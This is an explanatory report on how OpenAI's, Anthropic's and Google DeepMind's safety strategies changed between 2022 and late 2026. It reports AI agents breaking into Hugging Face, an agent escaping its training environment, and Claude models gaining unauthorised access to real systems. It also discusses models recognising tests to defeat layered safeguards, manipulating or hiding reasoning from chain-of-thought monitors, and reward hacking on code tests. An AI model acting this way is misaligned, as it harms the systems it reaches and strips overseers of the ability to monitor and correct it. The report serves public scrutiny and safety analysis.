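Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X with a short account of how the company would approach safety, emphasising rigorous testing, tight feedback loops and security. Kahn interpreted this as a turn towards testing the models then in development and away from theoretical work on future ones. OpenAI had always described its approach as empirical, so the change was in which models its safety work focused on. The Superalignment team had been working on a problem several years away, whereas Altman and Brockman wrote about matching safety work to "the stakes of each new model".

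OpenAI's mission alignment team is sometimes confused with its Superalignment team. OpenAI created the seven-person mission alignment team in September 2024, after dissolving Superalignment, to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI later dissolved this team too, but that is little evidence about OpenAI's technical plans.

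### The snapshot of 2025

OpenAI's next general statement, in 2025, covered much more than alignment research. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company called a "current snapshot" of its principles, discussed three kinds of failure: misuse by people, misaligned AI, and social disruption. Under its five principles, OpenAI would learn from deploying models step by step, combine several safeguards, look for safety methods that improve as models do, keep people in control, and treat safety as a shared effort.

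OpenAI wrote that it used to see AGI as a discontinuous moment, when AI would suddenly go from solving toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, developers can learn something about the next model from each one they release. OpenAI concluded that in such a world deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

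This history is slightly oversimplified. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers already expected the transition to AGI to be "somewhat continuous" and praised commercial use as a source of feedback. The snapshot's example of the old view is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld for fear of misuse, years before the 2022 post. Altman called that fear "a misplaced worry" in his 2026 principles. OpenAI may well have changed its mind, but this evidence doesn't support dating the change to 2025.

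The snapshot is more cautious about AI's role in alignment than the Superalignment plan was. OpenAI reported some progress, saying that critiques written by AI had helped people notice flaws while it trained a newer model, and that it had used the reasoning ability of a model called o1 to improve that model's alignment. It believed that greater intelligence could help to align superintelligence, but said this was "not yet proven". The snapshot omits the automated alignment researcher, the four-year goal and the 20 per cent pledge, and OpenAI did not explain what had happened to them. It also did not mention the research roadmap that it had said in 2023 it was planning to share.

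OpenAI kept scalable oversight as part of its approach. It wanted models to point out where they were uncertain and ask their supervisors for clarification. It also wanted people to be able to shut systems down even if those systems could copy themselves or change their objectives.

The biggest addition was layered defence, which OpenAI borrowed from fields such as aerospace and nuclear power. An accident would require every layer to fail at once. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, and they fail independently, only one such action in a thousand gets past all three. But if a model has learned to recognise when people are testing it, the same trick might defeat all three safeguards, and close to one in ten could get through. Layers are therefore less effective against a capable system that is trying to get around them than against ordinary faults.

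### Five layers on a livestream

In a livestream on 28 October 2025, OpenAI arranged its safety work into five layers, starting with the model's own motives and moving outwards:

- **Value alignment:** what the AI fundamentally cares about, and whether it follows high-level principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict.
- **Goal alignment:** how it follows instructions and deals with people.
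- **Reliability:** whether it is dependable on easy tasks and expresses uncertainty on hard ones.
- **Adversarial robustness:** whether it withstands deliberate attacks by people or other AI systems.
- **Systemic safety:** protections that don't depend on the AI being clever or well-meaning, such as restrictions on the data and devices it can reach.

OpenAI called value alignment the most important long-term safety question for superintelligence. As systems take on problems at the edge of human ability, people will find it harder to fully specify what they want, so the system's own principles have to fill the gaps. The company said it had not solved this problem.

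OpenAI kept the snapshot's idea of several defences and organised them more clearly into layers. It also put much more weight on reading a model's reasoning, which it described as promising but fragile. It hoped to have an AI system working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028, though it warned that these internal dates might be completely wrong. In 2023 OpenAI had set a date for solving alignment and had wanted an automated alignment researcher for that purpose, whereas the 2025 dates were for a researcher that could work on AI in general.

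For readers of the 2022 post or the snapshot, this was a change announced elsewhere.

### "An Alien Mind"

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* in response to the break-in and to early evidence of its next model's hacking ability. It announced measures including tighter security for OpenAI's research environments, more monitoring of models' reasoning, and further alignment research.

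Less than three weeks later, OpenAI's chief scientist gave a franker and more detailed account in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the central difficulty is generalisation: a model has to apply the values it learned in training to situations unlike any it has encountered. He described two main ways of training for this.

Developers can reward aligned behaviour directly by having an evaluator, usually another AI system, score a model's actions against a written standard such as a behaviour specification. Pachocki thought this worked well on average but failed in situations the training had not covered. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that plainly went against the spirit of what OpenAI had taught them.

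Developers can also draw on what the model learned from its original training text, for example by steering it towards the better-behaved characters in that text. Pachocki worried that later training on very hard objectives could erode this. The model may keep producing thoughts that sound aligned while distorting them to justify whatever achieves the goal.

The first of these methods is a quiet change from 2022, when OpenAI wanted AI to help people evaluate models but left the judgement to people. By 2026 AI systems usually made the judgement themselves. The amount of training involved perhaps made this unavoidable, but the change makes the 2022 warning about subtle flaws in AI assistants more pressing.

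Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, Pachocki thought that checking whether alignment had worked was arguably more important than the alignment techniques themselves. OpenAI's main bet was chain-of-thought monitoring. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it acts or answers. If developers reward only the outcome, not the steps, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in the steps, and a monitor can look for them there. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to avoid later pressure to tidy it up.

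Pachocki reported that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on this method, and gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so they can no longer leave all of the reasoning alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at manipulating it.
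- Newer models can do much more without writing any reasoning down.

He hoped to fix some of this, for instance by combining the method with monitors that read a network's internal activity. But he expected limited confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general.

The essay also revived the plan to automate research, in a different form. The first of the three priorities Pachocki listed for OpenAI included "building an automated AI researcher, iterating with it on the alignment problem". The 2022 plan had relied on a narrower system because OpenAI thought it would be easier to align. An automated AI researcher would be broader, and its research ability would also let it speed up the development of its own successors. Pachocki called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards it because he saw no other way to stay at the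 frontier. He did not, however, think the research community should greatly accelerate the process.

Mowshowitz (2026), in a newsletter article also titled *An Alien Mind*, read the essay as saying that developers had so far mostly steered progress towards recursive self-improvement and automated alignment researchers. The two aims are difficult to separate. Pachocki's best argument for pursuing them together is that past advances in alignment, including RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, came from general progress in AI. Pachocki acknowledged the obvious objection, that the same research might make models more capable faster than it makes them safer.

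The 2022 plan also assumed that people would find it easier to review alignment research than to produce it. Pachocki did not address this assumption directly, but his account makes it look less reliable. He wrote that as systems become more capable, results become harder to interpret and people find it harder to work out how capable a system is. Reviewers may still be able to follow a proof or a well-designed experiment. An argument that a new training method will keep a much smarter model honest would be harder to check, because researchers would have to test it by interpreting results and judging the model's capabilities, the two tasks Pachocki said were becoming more difficult.

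He concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI then had ten months left of the four years it had given itself in 2023.

The essay is the fullest explanation of OpenAI's alignment methods since the Superalignment announcement, but it is not always clear whether a given view is the company's or the chief scientist's. It appeared on OpenAI's website under his name, and he switched between "I" and "we". He presented the three priorities and the reliance on chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's, so it is fair to attribute them to the company. His hope that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace was his own.

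### The proposal of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's leaders went beyond the question of how to align AI and called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman, Brockman and the company itself signed, they wrote that even if developers built perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

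That sentence departs further from OpenAI's 2022 position than any of the changes in method do. In 2022, OpenAI hoped that each generation of AI would help people make its successors more aligned, and it set no limit on how far this process might go. In the new view, alignment is necessary but might not be enough.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported the two principles that Altman and Brockman proposed. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that labs needed shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and that the pause had significantly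 hurt its competitive position.

OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better predictions. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as someone guessing the roll of a fair eight-sided die. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had proposed the idea about a week earlier. Because perplexity measures capability, a lab can use it to decide when to stop and check a model, but not to determine whether the model is aligned.

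The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Pachocki had reported in September that OpenAI's main method of monitoring was weakening, so the company might already be close to that threshold. But Constantin noted that OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be, who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

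Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* had earlier argued that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and said that OpenAI did not yet know how to arrange this. The 2026 proposal adds a measure and a rule for when to proceed, but still no institution to apply them. It is closer to a policy on pace than to an alignment plan, and Pachocki's essay remains the better guide to how OpenAI expects to align its systems.

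### What happened to the claims of 2022

Several statements in the 2022 post were specific enough to check four years later.

| What OpenAI wrote in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| It would share alignment research openly when safe | Largely kept, as far as outsiders can see |
| It hoped to release a set of hard-to-evaluate coding tasks "soon" | Unclear: its later strategy statements don't mention the data set |
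| It planned to give outside alignment researchers access to a model that could help them | Unclear: its later strategy statements don't announce a model for this purpose |
| It was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability | It added both to the 2023 plan and still publishes related work, but has not given comparable spending figures |
| RLHF would not be sufficient to align AGI | Still its view, which it put more strongly in 2023 |
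| Language models were not independent agents "out of the box" | Overtaken in practice, because developers now train models to act as agents |
| It would need to adapt its approach as it learned more | It did, several times |

The evidence on openness is fairly good. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Research and releases*, an index of its safety work, listed 59 items. Recent ones included a study of what makes a chain of thought useful for oversight, a method for training monitors on a model's internal activity, and a framework for disclosing cases of misalignment, published with six initial reports. OpenAI has clearly continued to publish, though outsiders can't tell what it has held back.

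It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise of a research model, because general-purpose models have since become able to do much of the work that model was meant for. In 2022 OpenAI seems to have imagined a separate system for alignment research that it could give to outsiders once it was useful. Anyone can now pay to use the general-purpose models OpenAI releases, which could generously be counted as keeping the promise. But researchers outside the company don't get its most capable models while OpenAI is still testing them, when independent examination would be most valuable.

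OpenAI's claim about agents covered only language models before further training, and it may still be true of them. But the plan relied on that claim for reassurance, since a system without its own goals would be safer to use for alignment work. By 2026, Pachocki was describing models that operate computers, work with one another and carry out research projects, and he expected some agents to pursue their own objectives.

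### The 2022 page today

In August 2026, OpenAI's page for the post had no notice that a later document had replaced it. The page showed the original date, the three authors' names and invitations to apply for jobs, and a visitor could reasonably have assumed that the plan was current. OpenAI announced all of its later plans elsewhere.

The text of OpenAI's post has changed at least once. The summary at the top now has two sentences, but a copy that the blogger dmm (2022) made in August 2022 has another sentence before them: "Our approach to aligning AGI is empirical and iterative." Pablo Stafforini's website has a bibliographic entry for the post that includes the same extra sentence, so a copying error is unlikely.

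The missing line makes almost no difference to the meaning. OpenAI still describes its approach as "iterative, empirical" in the first body paragraph, and the long passages that dmm copied, on automated research and the plan's limitations, match the current page. Someone may have dropped the line while redesigning the website. But OpenAI still changed the page without notice, so readers can't assume from the date at the top that all the text is from 2022.

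All three authors left OpenAI within two years of the post. Fortune (2024) named Schulman, a co-founder, and Wu among the safety researchers who had left by late August 2024, after Leike's resignation in May. That report is too old to establish where any of them works in December 2026. Once they left, they no longer spoke for OpenAI, so only the company can say whether it still stands by the post.

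## Do Anthropic's 2023 core views still describe its strategy?

Anthropic's core views still describe fairly well why the company builds frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and why it prefers experiments to theory. They describe poorly the alignment methods it favours in 2026, and their claim that existing systems pose no imminent concern is badly out of date. Anthropic's chief executive has also begun to campaign for slower AI progress, which the company hoped for in 2023 but did not base its plans on.

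### The case for building frontier models

Anthropic based its strategy on a forecast. Several of its founders had worked out scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. Anthropic guessed that it would grow another thousandfold over the next five years, or about fourfold a year, which allowed for a slowdown. OpenAI had used about 250 times as much computing power for GPT-3 as for GPT-2. Many at Anthropic felt that a larger jump than that could bring human-level performance on most tasks, but the company said only that the probability of this within a decade was above 10 per cent.

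Much of this has happened. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that models had struggled to write a sensible line of code four years earlier and now wrote most of the software at the biggest AI companies. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that progress could become especially fast once AI helped with AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei reported that this had begun across the industry and was the main reason AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

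The forecast was alarming because nobody knew how to train a very powerful system to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic also feared that rapid progress would disrupt economies and the balance of power between countries, and that competition could push companies or governments into using systems they had no good reason to trust. Misalignment and disruption would make each other worse, since people build less carefully when they are rushed. Fixing the faults of existing models might not be enough, because some problems might appear only when systems were smart enough to understand their situation and deceive people.

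That possibility is central to Anthropic's stated reason for existing. If the most serious problems arise only in systems near human level, researchers can't study them in small models. Some safety methods also work only with large models. Anthropic's examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. If large models turned out to be dangerous, researchers would probably need large models to prove it. Anthropic thought renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because interpretability and training experiments require researchers to work on the model itself.

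Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers who build frontier models may speed up the arrival of dangerous ones, while those who hold back too far may end up studying systems that no longer matter. The company called this a balancing act and gave no rule for settling it. Its argument is a decent case for having an organisation that puts safety first and has its own large models, but a much weaker case for that organisation selling those models or trying to lead the field.

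### What Anthropic would do in each scenario

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard alignment would be. It described three scenarios and a role for itself in each.

| Scenario | What would be true | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques, such as RLHF and Constitutional AI, are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses, reduce near-term harms, and perhaps turn to helping policymakers with AI's effects on society |
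| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it | Identify the risks, then find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, or dictate its values | Gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can stop such systems from being built |

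"Core Views on AI Safety" also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the world might have to halt AI progress while researchers worked on safety. Because a pessimistic world could look like an optimistic one until very late, Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence otherwise.

Anthropic called this a portfolio approach. It wanted better techniques for making systems safe and better ways to measure how safe they were, because the two together would be useful in any scenario. If the techniques kept failing, for instance, good measurements would let the company convince others that the techniques didn't work.

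The post gives no probabilities, but an Anthropic employee wrote on the forum LessWrong that views inside the company varied widely and averaged out to a roughly even spread over the possibilities. He called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and wrote that nobody should create a potentially catastrophic system without very compelling evidence against that scenario.

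The same researcher said that Anthropic was nonetheless putting more of its effort into the easier scenarios. He thought the company could do the most good there, perhaps by raising the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent. He also considered simple techniques useful baselines, because in a pessimistic world they would appear to work and then fail subtly, and researchers would need the techniques in order to study that failure. He expected Anthropic to start more projects for pessimistic scenarios as it made progress on the easier ones.

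Readers immediately pointed out that a company can divide its research among scenarios, but it cannot both train a frontier model and refrain from training it. Training the model is helpful if alignment is moderately difficult, but might be disastrous if alignment is impossible.

### Six directions for research

Anthropic listed six lines of work, which it expected to be useful against different dangers and at different levels of capability.

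- **Mechanistic interpretability.** Anthropic wanted above all to recognise a model that was only playing along with its tests. A model that passes very hard tests might be safe or might be an excellent deceiver. Anthropic thought that telling these apart would be nearly impossible by other means and "merely very difficult" with interpretability.
- **Scalable oversight.** Researchers would turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision. They could also automate red-teaming, in which a system generates inputs likely to provoke bad behaviour and developers train the model to handle them better.
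- **Process-oriented learning.** Developers would reward a model for following steps that people understand and approve of, and not for achieving a result.
- **Understanding generalisation.** Researchers would trace a model's outputs back to its training data. If a model talks like a scheming AI, it may be repeating a story it has read, or it may have come to think that this is how AI assistants behave.
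- **Testing for dangerous failure modes.** Researchers would deliberately train traits such as deception into small models, then measure how those traits grow with size. Anthropic did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.
- **Societal impacts and evaluations.** This covered bias, misuse and economic effects, partly to inform policy.

If developers train a model to repair programs by rewarding it whenever the tests pass, it may learn to write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Process-oriented learning would instead reward sensible steps, such as finding the line that causes the error and explaining the repair, so the model would gain nothing from a trick it could not justify. But it would also have less reason to find good solutions that its supervisors don't understand, which is a serious drawback for a company that hopes AI will make discoveries.

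### Which parts were meant to last

Anthropic presented the plans in its post as provisional. It quoted a saying often credited to Dwight Eisenhower, "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless", and compared its plans to short-term bets. At the end of the post, it predicted that its approach and spending would "rapidly adjust" as it learned which scenario it was in.

These warnings apply to the next steps in research, so stopping work on one of the six directions doesn't break Anthropic's word. But the warnings don't obviously extend to what Anthropic said it would do in a pessimistic scenario, or to its plan to make public commitments about training. Anthropic presented both as consequences of taking the risk seriously, and they would mean little if it could drop them as easily as an experiment.

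The research plans in the core views lasted at least nine months. In December 2023, Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, gave US senators the same six research directions, often in the same words. Jared Kaplan is a co-founder of Anthropic and was then its chief science officer, so senators would have had good reason to treat the list as current.

### Process-oriented learning

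In 2023 Anthropic believed that process-oriented learning "may be the most promising path" to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. It said in nearly the same words that scalable oversight might be the most promising approach for systems that exceed human abilities. Kaplan repeated the claim about process-oriented learning to the Senate.

By autumn 2026, process-oriented learning was no longer prominent. *Alignment*, the web page of Anthropic's alignment team, divides the work into two areas: alignment training, and evaluation and oversight. The description of each area leaves out process-oriented learning. The team also describes an effort to develop the ideal persona for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That effort was not among the six directions of 2023.

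*Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, explains the thinking behind this work. They wanted Claude to rely on good values and sound judgement, with only a few fixed rules, partly because narrow training often has broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, Claude might conclude that it was the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about people's needs.

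Anthropic had raised a similar possibility as a research question in 2023, asking whether a worrying behaviour could become part of a model's idea of an AI assistant. By 2026 it was designing its training around the answer. The work on generalisation seems to have become a main method of alignment, while the method that Anthropic had called perhaps the most promising was no longer prominent.

Recent failures also suggest that Anthropic did not train its models only with process-oriented learning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discussed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute had reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning,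 and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Process-oriented learning was supposed to remove the reward for such behaviour. Either Anthropic also used other training methods, or this one protected less than it had hoped.

Some of the work may continue under another name, and the two approaches are compatible. But the 2023 post would give a reader the wrong idea of Anthropic's priorities, and the lack of a correction on that page looks like a lapse.

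### The bet on interpretability

In its 2023 core views, Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a "big, risky bet", and it still pursues it. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had set the company the goal of reliably detecting most problems in AI models by 2027. Amodei announced the goal in an essay, where he wrote that he was very concerned about deploying powerful systems without a better understanding of how they work.

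The deadline made the bet easier to judge, although people could still disagree about what counts as "most problems". In November 2026, Amodei still listed how well developers can look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether they lose control of it.

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that interpretability would eventually let it review a model much as programmers review code. It cannot do this yet, and it still assesses its models by combining several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models and tests of behaviour. If interpretability could provide strong guarantees of safety, Anthropic would have much less need for the other evidence.

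### Capabilities research and the release of models

Anthropic sorted its research into three categories. Capabilities research makes models generally better at tasks. Alignment capabilities research develops methods for training them to be helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science tests whether those methods work. Anthropic generally did not publish its capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities.

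The categories overlap. Anthropic acknowledged that RLHF, for example, makes models both safer and more valuable as products. When a LessWrong reader asked where it drew the line, Anthropic replied that it did not consider any entire area of research safe to publish. Staff weighed the safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI development, and sent difficult cases to a formal review.

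Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic still follows this policy of deciding case by case what to publish. They can't see what it holds back, and almost any publication record would be consistent with the policy.

Anthropic's restraint with its models is easier to check. In 2023 it said it aimed to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities. As an example, it said it had used the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research and began to deploy it only once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. By November 2026, Anthropic was no longer waiting for others to catch up. In an *Announcements* entry dated 9 November, it promoted two new models as setting "a new bar" in coding, finance and the sciences.

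In his November essay, Amodei gave a "Race to the Top" as a reason for wanting to lead. In such a race, a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses competition for staff and customers to push rivals into copying them. He wrote that this works better for the leading company, although being ahead also accelerates the field. This is a coherent defence of Anthropic's behaviour, but he presented it as the company's original theory rather than a change from the restraint of 2022 and 2023.

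Three weeks after the announcement, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic had also held back a model in 2022 that was more advanced than those available to the public, but its stated concern in 2026 was that its own safeguards were falling behind.

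### Commitments on training

The core views contain two promises that outsiders could check. Anthropic planned to publicly commit not to develop models beyond a certain capability level unless it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. It expected to do both "in the near future".

Anthropic kept the first promise within about six months, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It has since revised the policy many times and kept the earlier versions online. Kaplan told senators that the policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

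Anthropic now describes the policy a little differently. Its *Voluntary commitments* states that the company will add security and deployment safeguards when a capability threshold is reached, which falls slightly short of promising not to develop the model without them. Anthropic announced the revisions, so a critic who wants to know its commitments should quote the current policy rather than the 2023 post.

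Anthropic made its strongest commitment to outside evaluation later, in September 2026, when Amodei pledged that it would admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. This went further than anything Anthropic promised in 2023. By late November, Amodei reported that the work had begun.

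### Sounding the alarm

Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if the evidence showed that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe. It has not reported such evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, judged it "very unlikely" that the models it covered had severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic supported this judgement with four claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it had trained these models, and the results of its alignment assessment. Each claim alone justified only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is reasonable only if they would fail independently. Models that recognise tests could undermine several of the claims at once, as they could OpenAI's layers of defence. Anthropic listed this possibility among the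 report's limitations, along with the chance that a model's tendencies change suddenly with scale.

The company's official view in August was therefore fairly reassuring about the models it had, but its chief executive was much less reassuring about where AI was heading. In January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei had warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent action. In the essay itself, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also rejected what he called doomerism and described the belief that disaster is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling.

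In September he went further and called for AI companies to slow down. Besides the effect of AI on AI research, he cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to keep training models but take enough time to align each one and add safeguards, and to have outsiders confirm that they had. Anthropic could start on its own by admitting evaluators, but slowing the field would also require cooperation among companies in democratic countries, and eventually between democratic and authoritarian governments.

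This is a real change from 2023, when Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI to develop over centuries but had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated "and not the ones we hope for". Amodei's explanation was that the models had changed. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He compared using them to study the dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wrote that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

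His reasoning fits the core views better than one might expect. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had to build frontier models because researchers could not study the worst problems without them. Once models show those problems, researchers can study them and have less reason to hurry towards the next model. Someone who still accepted the 2023 argument could therefore support slowing down in 2026 if they believed models had begun to show those problems.

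The plan for pessimistic scenarios is harder to reconcile with what Amodei has written since. The plan was to raise an alarm, and it depended on the world's institutions being able to prevent the development of dangerous AI. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*, from April 2025, called the technology's progress inexorable and said: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In November 2026 he still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop the technology first. If he is right that nobody can stop AI development, an alarm would achieve much less than Anthropic suggested in 2023.

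Amodei did add that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This preserves part of the original promise, but it covers only Anthropic and depends on the company's own judgement. Anthropic has never had an agreed test for the pessimistic scenario. Its staff said in 2023 that their main aim was to be able to recognise such a scenario at all, and the core views do not specify how much evidence would be enough. Without such a test, it is unclear whether Anthropic still follows its default of acting as though it might be in that scenario. Its warnings in 2026 show that it is willing to alarm people, but not whether it would give up its own models.

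The table gives the position on each claim in late 2026.

| What Anthropic wrote in 2023 | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Process-oriented learning may be the most promising path | Probably changed without notice | Anthropic's alignment team page |
| Interpretability is a big, risky bet | Kept, with a goal for 2027 | Amodei's 2025 essay |
| It generally does not publish capabilities research | Unclear | Anthropic staff described a case-by-case policy in 2023 |
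| It is careful about showing frontier capabilities | Changed without notice, then partly restored by the pause | Anthropic's November 2026 announcement |
| It will make public commitments on training | Kept, then changed and announced | Anthropic's policy page |
| It will allow independent evaluation | Kept | Amodei's November 2026 essay |
| It will sound the alarm in a pessimistic scenario | Unclear, since it does not think the evidence points to one | Anthropic's risk report |
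| It must prepare for rapid progress, though it might prefer a slower pace | Changed and announced elsewhere | Amodei's September 2026 essay |

### The wording then and now

On 29 July 2026 the core views page still had its original date, 8 March 2023, and no note about revisions. The text was almost the same as in a full copy of Anthropic's post that appeared on the EA Forum in March 2023. Three small differences stand out:

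- The forum copy has "clues" in a sentence about tracing a model's outputs to its training data, where the website has "cues".
- The forum copy labels Anthropic's two main goals (i) and (ii), and the website labels them (1) and (2).
- Some of the forum copy's headings have more capital letters.

None of these differences affects the meaning, and they may not be edits to the page, since whoever prepared the forum copy could have corrected "cues" to the more natural word. Kaplan used "cues" in the matching sentence of his Senate statement, so if Anthropic did change the page, it had probably done so by December 2023. The promise about training and the forecast of human-level AI match what readers quoted on LessWrong when the post was new. The summary also still has an apparent slip, a "profile" of safety research where the rest of the post has "portfolio".

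Critics who quote the 2023 wording therefore face little risk that it has been silently edited. The greater risk is that an unchanged sentence has become misleading. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe "the systems available today" posed an imminent concern, which was a reasonable judgement about the models of March 2023. In July 2026 the same sentence appeared above a link to the launch of Claude Opus 5, and the next day Anthropic reported the three incidents of unauthorised access. Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding one dated line. It already does something similar in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, where it archives safety goals that it has completed or changed.

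### The link from Claude's constitution

Anthropic has not abandoned the core views. When it published Claude's constitution in January 2026, it referred readers to them for its reasons for building a technology it considers dangerous. The reference was still in the web version that May. A company would be unlikely to cite a text it considered obsolete in such a document, particularly one it also uses to train its models.

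Askell and colleagues cited the core views for the argument that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others. That isn't quite the argument in the core views. In 2023 Anthropic made a related argument, that safety researchers needed frontier models to do their work. It also worried about cautious researchers falling behind, but mainly because this would slow their research. Readers have to infer the part about less careful competitors.

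The difference affects how far ahead Anthropic should try to be. A company that needs large models for research can do most of that research a little behind the leaders. A company that wants to keep less careful developers from leading, or to influence its rivals through a Race to the Top, has a reason to lead. Amodei wrote in November that "our theory of change remains the same today", but the theory he described was the Race to the Top, a phrase that does not appear in the core views.

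Anthropic has since published another general statement of its aims, but it does not replace the post. The first aim in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". In the foreword to the full *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promised a new edition every year that sets out how the company defines success and what progress it has made. Those editions may become the natural place to say which research bets have changed.

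For now, the constitution's reference to the core views is good evidence that Anthropic still stands by the general case for safety research at the frontier, and a critic can fairly quote the core views on that point. But the reference isn't evidence that Anthropic still ranks its research methods as it did in 2023.

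## What does Google DeepMind's 2025 paper commit the company to?

Google DeepMind's paper commits the company to very little that an outsider could enforce. In it, Shah and colleagues explain which dangers they want to address, which methods they favour, and which assumptions about AI progress led them to those methods. In July 2026 their team still recommended the paper as the best account of its overall vision, although the team had by then changed direction in interpretability and begun to work on aligning current models.

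### Four kinds of risk

Shah and colleagues thought developers have to prepare for severe harms, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity, before the evidence is conclusive, even though some of the preparations may turn out to be unnecessary. For many of AI's other risks, they thought developers could release products in stages, watch for accidents and fix what goes wrong, as developers of most technologies can. The paper covers only severe harms, and it leaves the exact threshold open because Shah and colleagues thought society, not Google DeepMind, should set it.

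They identified four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example in a cyberattack.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** an AI system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, so correcting any one of them would not prevent it. People might, for instance, gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they lose control.

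The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and leaves mistakes to ordinary safety engineering. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because each needs its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a company can't create alone. They also called governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work they described.

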